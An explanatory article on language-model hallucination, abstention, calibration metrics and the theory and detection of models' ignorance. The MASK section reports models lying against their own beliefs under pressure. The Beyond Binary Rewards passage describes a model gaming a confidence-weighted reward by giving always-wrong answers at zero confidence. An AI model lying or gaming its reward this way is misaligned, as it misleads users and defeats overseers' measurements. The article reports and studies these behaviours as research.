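# Whether generative models can be trained to report the limits of what they know

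## What it means for a model to report what it does not know

A generative language model is a program that writes text roughly one word at a time, picking each word according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them for facts as they would a search engine. Many of the answers are right, but when a model lacks a fact, it often produces a specific, fluent answer anyway. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported. A model that reported the limits of its knowledge would instead say that it does not know, how likely its answer is to be right, or where the claim comes from.

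OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. When the researchers asked for his birthday, it gave three dates, also all wrong. Anyone who had asked for the title only once would have seen a single, confident answer. The disagreement between the answers indicates that the model didn't know the title, since it would presumably have given the same one each time if it could recall it.

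The words "recall" and "know" apply loosely to a program. When researchers say a model knows a fact, they usually mean it can state the fact from its trained weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) without looking anything up. They call this parametric knowledge.

### Where the answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI points out that no label marks a statement as true or false. The procedure is the same for a birthday from ten thousand articles, a birthday from one obituary and a misprinted birthday. OpenAI's researchers argue that this leads to errors on arbitrary, rarely mentioned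 facts.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in which supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect example prompts, each with the answer the assistant should give, and training makes those answers more probable. The model learns the form of a good answer as well as its content. If every example answers its question outright, none shows the model how to decline to guess.

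In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or, in subjects like mathematics, from an automatic check against a known solution. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes the standard reward for automatic checks as binary, based on whether the answer is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

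### Ways of not knowing

A model can lack an answer for different reasons, and what it should say depends on the reason. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes knowledge that a particular model lacks from what no human knows. Kalai's dissertation title is the first kind, because plenty of people could find it. If the training text never included it, the useful reply is "I don't know", perhaps with a suggestion of where to look.

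A fact that appeared once in training is harder to classify as known or unknown, because the weights may hold a faint trace of it. The survey has a category for knowledge that depends on the wording of the question, where the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold under at least one phrasing but not under another. Facts that appeared once or twice in training plausibly often fall into this category, although the survey sorts facts by the model's behaviour, not by how often they appeared. A degree of confidence describes the model's knowledge of such a fact better than "it knows" or "it doesn't".

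Some questions are unanswerable as asked. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out, so the model has to ask for it. More medical knowledge would not help. The researchers' benchmark also covers questions with a false premise, an unclear intention, or no agreed answer, and questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint.

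When a fact changes after training ends, the model states what used to be true, and its training may have included nothing to indicate that the answer was uncertain. Its answers can also be more outdated than the official cut-off date suggests. The survey cites work showing that Llama 2, with training data reaching into 2022, tended to answer with information from years such as 2019.

Models that take both images and text can confidently describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images in 20 categories, without supplying the images. The models described visual details with confidence over 60% of the time on average. With the extra prompt instructions that are common in model evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Melanoma and heart attacks were among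 the most common findings when models were asked for a diagnosis from missing medical images. *Mirage* distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination because the model is wrong about the input it received, rather than about some detail of the world.

Training can make vision-language models less likely to answer questions about images they haven't been given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports tests on ten base models given blank or unrelated images. Before training, they answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After training, they did so in 3% to 18% of cases, but they also declined some questions when they had the right image.

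Finally, a model can state a true claim with no record of where it came from. Ordinary pretraining blends all the documents into one set of weights and keeps no record of which document contributed what. If a user asks for a reference, the model has to generate one the same way it generates any other text.

### What the report can consist of

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Researchers define it differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that answers part of a question and explains why the rest has no answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also tells the user how to find reliable information.

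A stated degree of confidence, in words or as a percentage, gives the user more information. A confidence of 70% may be enough for someone settling a pub quiz but not for someone checking a drug dose. Source attribution names the document that a claim came from or that supports it, so the user can check the claim. Source authentication is the separate task of establishing that the document exists, contains what the model claims, and is credible.

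None of these can replace the others. "30% confident" is a poor reply to a question with a false premise, because the user needs to be told that the premise is false. A model may also state an outdated fact with high confidence and cite a real source for it, and the reader could notice the problem only from the source's date.

### Honesty and accuracy

A model can hold a correct belief and still misreport it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model states from what it believes and from what is true. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when it contradicts its belief in order to mislead. As a working definition, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The researchers asked about each proposition several times in neutral terms, and also inside a scenario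 that gave the model a reason to misstate it. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

Kalai's birthday example doesn't fit this scheme well. When a model's neutral answers contradict one another, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and don't count the case as a lie. A model could therefore invent a different birthday each time it was asked and still get a perfect honesty score on their measure. That is reasonable for a test of lying, but reporting ignorance requires a broader definition of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge, the ability to tell what the model knows from what it doesn't, and self-expression, the ability to convey this faithfully in its output. An invented birthday is a failure of one or the other,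 but it is hard to tell from the outside whether the model has no signal of its ignorance or has one that doesn't affect its answer.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) gets round this by assuming that when a commonly used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. Researchers can then treat wrong answers as a sign of ignorance. The assumption is weakest for popular misconceptions, because a model may well have learned them from its training text, and it would be honest in repeating a misconception it believed.

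### Calibration

One answer cannot show whether "80% sure" was an honest report, but a few hundred can. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

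$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can compute this exactly from a finite number of answers. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and look at the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

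$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $n$ is the total number of answers. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is the average stated confidence. A perfect score is zero, which means acc equals conf in every bin.

The choice of bins can greatly change the measured calibration error. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at confidence 0.6 and gets 40 right, then answers 50 more at confidence 0.8 and gets 30 right. It is more confident on the questions it gets right less often. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each off by 0.2, so the error is 0.2. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the error is zero. *An Entropic Metric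 for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises this dependence on bins and adds that, because the measure uses averages, one wildly incorrect prediction may barely change it.

The Brier score, from 1950, needs no bins. For each answer it takes the stated confidence $p_i$, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over all $n$ answers:

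$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is that 1 or 0. Lower is better. The score also reflects whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the expected calibration error can miss completely. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and says "60%" every time. Its calibration error is zero, and its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. Its Brier score is 0.24. Another model also gets 60 right, but says "95%" on those and "5%" on the 40 it gets wrong. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.05, and its Brier score is far better, at 0.0025.

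Calibration error and the Brier score can both be perfect for a model that gets every answer wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a toy task in which the reward combined correctness with a logarithmic rule for grading stated confidence. The model learned to give an invalid answer, which could never be right, and to state zero confidence in it. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.00, and it got nothing right. The researchers had predicted this collapse and chose the task to show it, so the result is little evidence of how often such collapses happen in practice. It does show that a calibration figure needs an accuracy figure next to it.

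### Two models and a hundred questions

Abstention complicates the scoring further. Take two imaginary models and the same 100 questions. Model A rarely holds back, and model B often does.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Coverage (share attempted) | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 30 | 50 |
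| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of all not answered correctly) | 30/40 = 75% | 5/45 = 11% |

Model A is more accurate than model B, 60 to 55, but B's net score is 20 points higher, and their hallucination rates differ widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines net score and hallucination rate for a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. The benchmark also has a class for partly correct answers, which this example leaves out.

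A makes 30 more attempts than B, with 5 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. B therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the reward for a right one. Someone who can easily check every answer might still prefer A.

Others, including OpenAI, use "hallucination rate" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions. By that definition, A's rate is 30% and B's is 5%. *KGHaluBench* also counts over all responses, and two real models it tested are much like A and B. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the reference descriptions in 38.80% of cases, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30.00% of its responses, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

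A model that abstains on all 100 questions is useless, but its hallucination rate is zero on either definition. Net score does not show the problem very well either. The model would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested, most of which gave more wrong answers than right ones. Coverage and accuracy show the problem clearly, because both would be zero.

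## Why next-word training produces confident falsehoods

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that fits its training text as closely as pretraining encourages will produce false statements about certain facts, even if the text contains no errors. The result cannot hold for every language model, because one that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. The theorems below follow the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, which revises the preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025.

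In OpenAI's preprint, the researchers argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not it generates text word by word. The word-by-word format can seem responsible because a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to finish with a date. But any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next word, so the format makes no statistical difference.

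### Judging statements and writing them

The proof starts with an easier task than writing, in which a program labels each statement in a list as valid or not. All the statements are plausible, but half are valid ones from real text and half are errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is-it-valid" problem. Learning theory already explains when programs fail at tasks like this. They do well on spelling, which has patterns to learn, but badly on birthdays, which have none.

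Any language model can do the sorting. It assigns a probability to every statement, so one can choose a cut-off and label everything above it valid and everything else an error. The proof uses a cut-off of $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors and $|E|$ is the number of them. This is the probability that each error would have if someone picked among the errors blindly. Theorem 1 then connects the two tasks:

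$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model mislabels in the sorting test. $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. For birthdays this ratio is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the statements that the model rates above the cut-off, taken together, appear in its output and how often they appear in real text.

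For example, a model might have learned the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people, all of whose birthdays come up equally often in real text. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 364,000 possible errors and the cut-off is 1/364,000. The model gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cut-off, and each date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365,000, just below it. It therefore labels the true birthdays of those 200 people as errors. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. With $\delta$ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9% rather than 20%, because one in 365 of its guesses about the unknown people is right.

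The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mix. The model produces each falsehood above the cut-off with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, but each one makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Falsehoods above the cut-off are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

If 20% of real text consists of statements to which the model assigns a probability below the cut-off, then 20% of a calibrated model's output must also consist of such statements. The true ones can't fill that 20%, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so falsehoods make up the rest.

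### Why pretraining leads to calibration

"Calibration" here compares how often statements occur in the model's output with how often they occur in text. It doesn't refer to the confidence a model states in words. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

Pretraining pushes $\delta$ down because it minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. Suppose statements above the cut-off make up 80% of real text but only 75% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and shrinking the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment has magnitude exactly $\delta$. At a minimum of the loss, this slope must be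 zero, and so must $\delta$, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This support is only indirect because, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, choosing among four options is different from generating statements.

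### Facts that appear only once

Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. A model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these depends on how many of them its training text left out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their number, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerns someone who appears nowhere in the other 999. The next mention collected should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the share of mentions whose subject appears exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

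In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training. If people then ask a pretrained model about birthdays in the same proportions as in the training data, about 20% of the questions will concern someone it has never read about. The model has no information about these birthdays, and a blind guess is right once in 365 times, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

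The proof holds even if the model has memorized every fact that appears only once in its training text. Those facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts the text never included. The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people, and famous people account for many of the mentions, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

Theorem 3 gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

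$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%. With a million examples, the bound is under 8%, so the rule of thumb is accurate only for large training sets.

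The proof uses the fact that training can't depend on answers that were missing from the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if someone drew them at random after training, and no classifier can beat chance on dates that nobody has drawn yet. The bound is close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has read and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. In the example with 100 million training examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

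Kalai and Vempala first connected the Good-Turing estimate with hallucination. Their model produced statements unprompted and had no way to abstain. One of their examples was posts about who had what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes.

In simulations described in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This made calibration worse and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, as one would expect if miscalibration can lower the error rate. The corpus had only around 5,000 examples, far fewer than commercial models are trained on, so the simulations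 are weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models.

The singleton rate gives a lower bound on errors, and it doesn't account for some notorious ones. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because CVs, web pages and indexes mention most publications several times. Models still invent them, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain miscounted letters similarly. In OpenAI's tests, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts. Such models process text in chunks of several letters, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one.

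### Why cleaner data and more abstentions are not enough

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis shows that removing errors from the training text and adding many examples of people saying "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations.

Removing errors from the training text can't lower the error rate below the bound, because the theorems already assume error-free text. It is still worthwhile because models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories they have read, but it can't teach a model a birthday that the text never mentioned.

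The proof counts "I don't know" as a valid answer and lets the training text contain any amount of it. Suppose that when people in the training text are asked for an obscure person's birthday, 30% say they don't know and 70% give the right date. A calibrated model copies these proportions, so when asked about someone it has never read about, it says "I don't know" 30% of the time and gives a date 70% of the time, nearly always a wrong one. The model has learned how often people answer such questions, but that frequency doesn't show whether the model itself knows the answer to this one.

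More abstentions in the training text would lower the error rate by making the model abstain more often. But a calibrated model would also output "I don't know" for birthdays it had memorised, wherever the text did so. It would help to place the abstentions on the questions that this model can't answer. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it fixes the rate of abstention for each question before anyone draws the training sample. Developers can find out which questions a model fails on by testing it after pretraining, so this work belongs in post-training.

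Several other assumptions also simplify the setting. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. The training examples are dialogues drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher without it. Dropping the assumption that answers are unrelated can lower error rates, because a model trained on text that gives one twin's birthday could work out the other twin's without having read it.

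A larger training set may not solve the problem either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant however large the dataset grows.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question how much of this is due to calibration. They work with Kalai and Vempala's original framework and define "innovation" as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model that is missing many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Bad calibration alone therefore doesn't prevent hallucination. The model has to stop making statements outside its training data, for example by answering "I don't know" instead of inventing a date.

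Their proof borrows an assumption from Kalai and Vempala that, given the training data, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but plainly wrong for arithmetic, or for a conclusion that follows from two facts in the text. The framework also counts anything absent from the source as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. Much of what people want from a model is new statements of this kind. The result gives reason to expect errors about arbitrary facts, but it is a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning will go wrong.

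### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that every language model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They imagine a world in which each input has a single correct output. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

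The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It assigns a number to every language model, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and to every possible question. It then defines the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, so model 30 is wrong on question 30 and every question after it.

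The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and nothing shows that the real world is like that. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. They also list tasks that no model could finish in a reasonable time, such as writing out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, where each extra letter doubles the number of strings. Those limits are real, but a model could say that it can't do such a task.

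A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. Model 30 would then fail on fewer than one question in 500 million. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero, even though the set of failures stays infinite. They conclude that diagonal arguments can't explain the hallucinations people encounter in practice. Having enough good data is a demanding requirement, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem addresses what happens when it isn't met.

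The most direct way for a model to avoid confident falsehoods is to abstain. OpenAI's preprint describes a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It does sums, gives the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to everything outside its range. This system never hallucinates, but by Theorem 1 it must be badly calibrated. The preprint therefore calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained.

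Xu and colleagues also considered abstention. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that once it answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. This is true, but it makes hallucination "inevitable" only in a weak sense. The argument is strongest where the training examples leave the answer open, because the model then cannot tell which possible world it is in, but it ought to abstain on those questions anyway. Their main theorem also excludes models that receive outside information, for example from a database.

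*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows a limit on abstention in mathematics. In a formal system strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. No program that always replies can say "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every disprovable one, and "I don't know" to some or all of the rest. A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, but on an undecidable statement the search would never end. If it stops early, it will miss some statements that it could have settled.

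So in these domains, a program that never hallucinates must leave some answerable questions unanswered. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate. It doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can settle every statement. It also doesn't prevent a model from admitting that it doesn't know a birthday.

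### What the theorems leave to post-training

Theorem 1 also implies that a model with few errors on unlearnable facts must have a large $\delta$. To produce such a model, post-training has to make it worse at imitating text, because it must say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays far more often than its training text does. The model can abstain on every birthday it hasn't read and still be calibrated in the everyday sense, meaning that it is right 95% of the time when it says "95% sure".

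In the idealised example, the model has the information it needs to abstain. It puts its probability on one date for a person it has read about and spreads it over 365 dates for a person it hasn't. The theorems don't establish whether real models have such a clear signal, or whether training can make them act on it.

Current post-training doesn't reliably teach models to report the limits of what they know. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and got three different wrong expansions. They attribute the persistence of such answers largely to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

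## Whether a model carries a usable signal of its own ignorance

Training can teach a model to report its ignorance only if something inside the model differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Models do have such a signal. It works fairly well on subjects similar to those researchers tuned it on, but often much worse on others. Most of it seems to reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what one particular model knows.

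Researchers usually grade such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC ignores calibration, so a signal that gives 2% confidence to every right answer and 1% to every wrong one still scores 1.

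### Asking the model

The simplest way to look for such a signal is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion weights. In one method, the model answered a question, then saw the question and its answer again with two options, "True" and "False". The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "True". This was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it had 20 worked examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

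The researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The models did badly when that was the right answer, and even the largest model chose it too rarely.

A second method asked about the question alone. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, they trained the model, through an extra output added for the purpose, to give a probability of two thirds that it knew the answer. They then tested the largest model on other tasks:

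| Test task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly all the story questions, so a system relying on it would have declined almost everything. Training on more tasks helped even with school maths, which was in neither training set.

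The signal also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model had not been trained to make these estimates with articles in the prompt. Most of the models tested had only been pretrained, and post-training can distort calibration.

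A model's statements about what it knows can also contradict its answers. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it didn't know when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question. On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked the question alone, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

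### Measuring disagreement between answers

The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai showed by its inconsistency that it didn't know the date. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this kind of disagreement. The method is meant to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they can change when the model is rerun with different random numbers.

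The model first answers the same question ten times. A second language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question is about France's capital. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This version only counts answers. The researchers' main version also uses the probability the model gave each answer, and the two perform about equally well.

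One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the right one, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose seven answers out of ten name G12C and three name G12D. The semantic entropy is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. Other splits give these values:

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| All ten agree | 0 |
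| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30 in every row, which is why the grouping matters.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of question sets and models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion weights). Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.691. For longer texts, the researchers broke 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the disagreement between GPT-4's new answers. This also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

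The method can group answers incorrectly. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

A more serious weakness of semantic entropy is that a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. On the other five question sets, asking the model scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and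 semantic entropy did better on four of them. The two methods therefore fail on different questions, and neither is reliable on a model this small.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. To build one, researchers run the model on a set of questions and record the activations at the end of each question and whether the model's answer was right. They then fit a formula, often a logistic regression, that uses the activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The fitted probe can flag a question the model is likely to get wrong before the model writes a word, while semantic entropy needs ten answers.

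Probes need labelled examples, so they can perform worse when the subject changes. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe fitted to 400 questions from each question set had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when they fitted it on one set and tested it on another. Semantic entropy uses no labelled examples, so it requires no retraining for a new subject.

It is also unclear what probes detect. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that support different answers. Orgad and colleagues found that a model's activations can encode the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Chi and colleagues found that a model's activations look the same whether it retrieves a right or a wrong fact from memory. If Chi and colleagues are right, a probe can detect that the model has retrieved something from memory, but not whether it is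 true. Probes, like semantic entropy, would then miss misconceptions.

### The familiar-name circuit

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about its ignorance, but not that the model uses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this information. The paper breaks the model's activations down into "features", patterns that respond to recognisable things such as a famous name, and follows how features strengthen or suppress one another.

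By default, this model declines to answer. One group of features pushes it to say that it can't answer a question. If the question contains a name the model recognises, other features suppress that group, and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude said basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it said it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin played chess. Because changing the signal changed the answer, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the model uses the signal.

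The circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but knows little about the person. Claude recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for a paper he had written, it named a famous one by other people. This probably happened because his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though Claude couldn't recall any of his papers. A name can appear in thousands of articles that never mention the person's birthday, so familiarity is a poor guide to whether a model knows a specific fact.

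The researchers traced this circuit in one model on a small number of prompts, and report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Other models may handle unfamiliar names differently.

### Whether a model knows its limits better than an outsider does

A model that gives itself a low chance of answering a question about an obscure medieval bishop may only have learned that such questions are hard. Another model that had learned this could make the same prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test: a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than a different model with the same outside information.

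Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on two models of the same design with different pretraining data. Model A alone answered 650 trivia questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. A's average estimate of its chance of answering correctly was 46% on the questions only A could answer and 41% on those only B could answer. B's average estimate was 48% on the questions only B could answer and 41% on those only A could answer. Each model's estimates therefore contained some information about its own knowledge, but not much.

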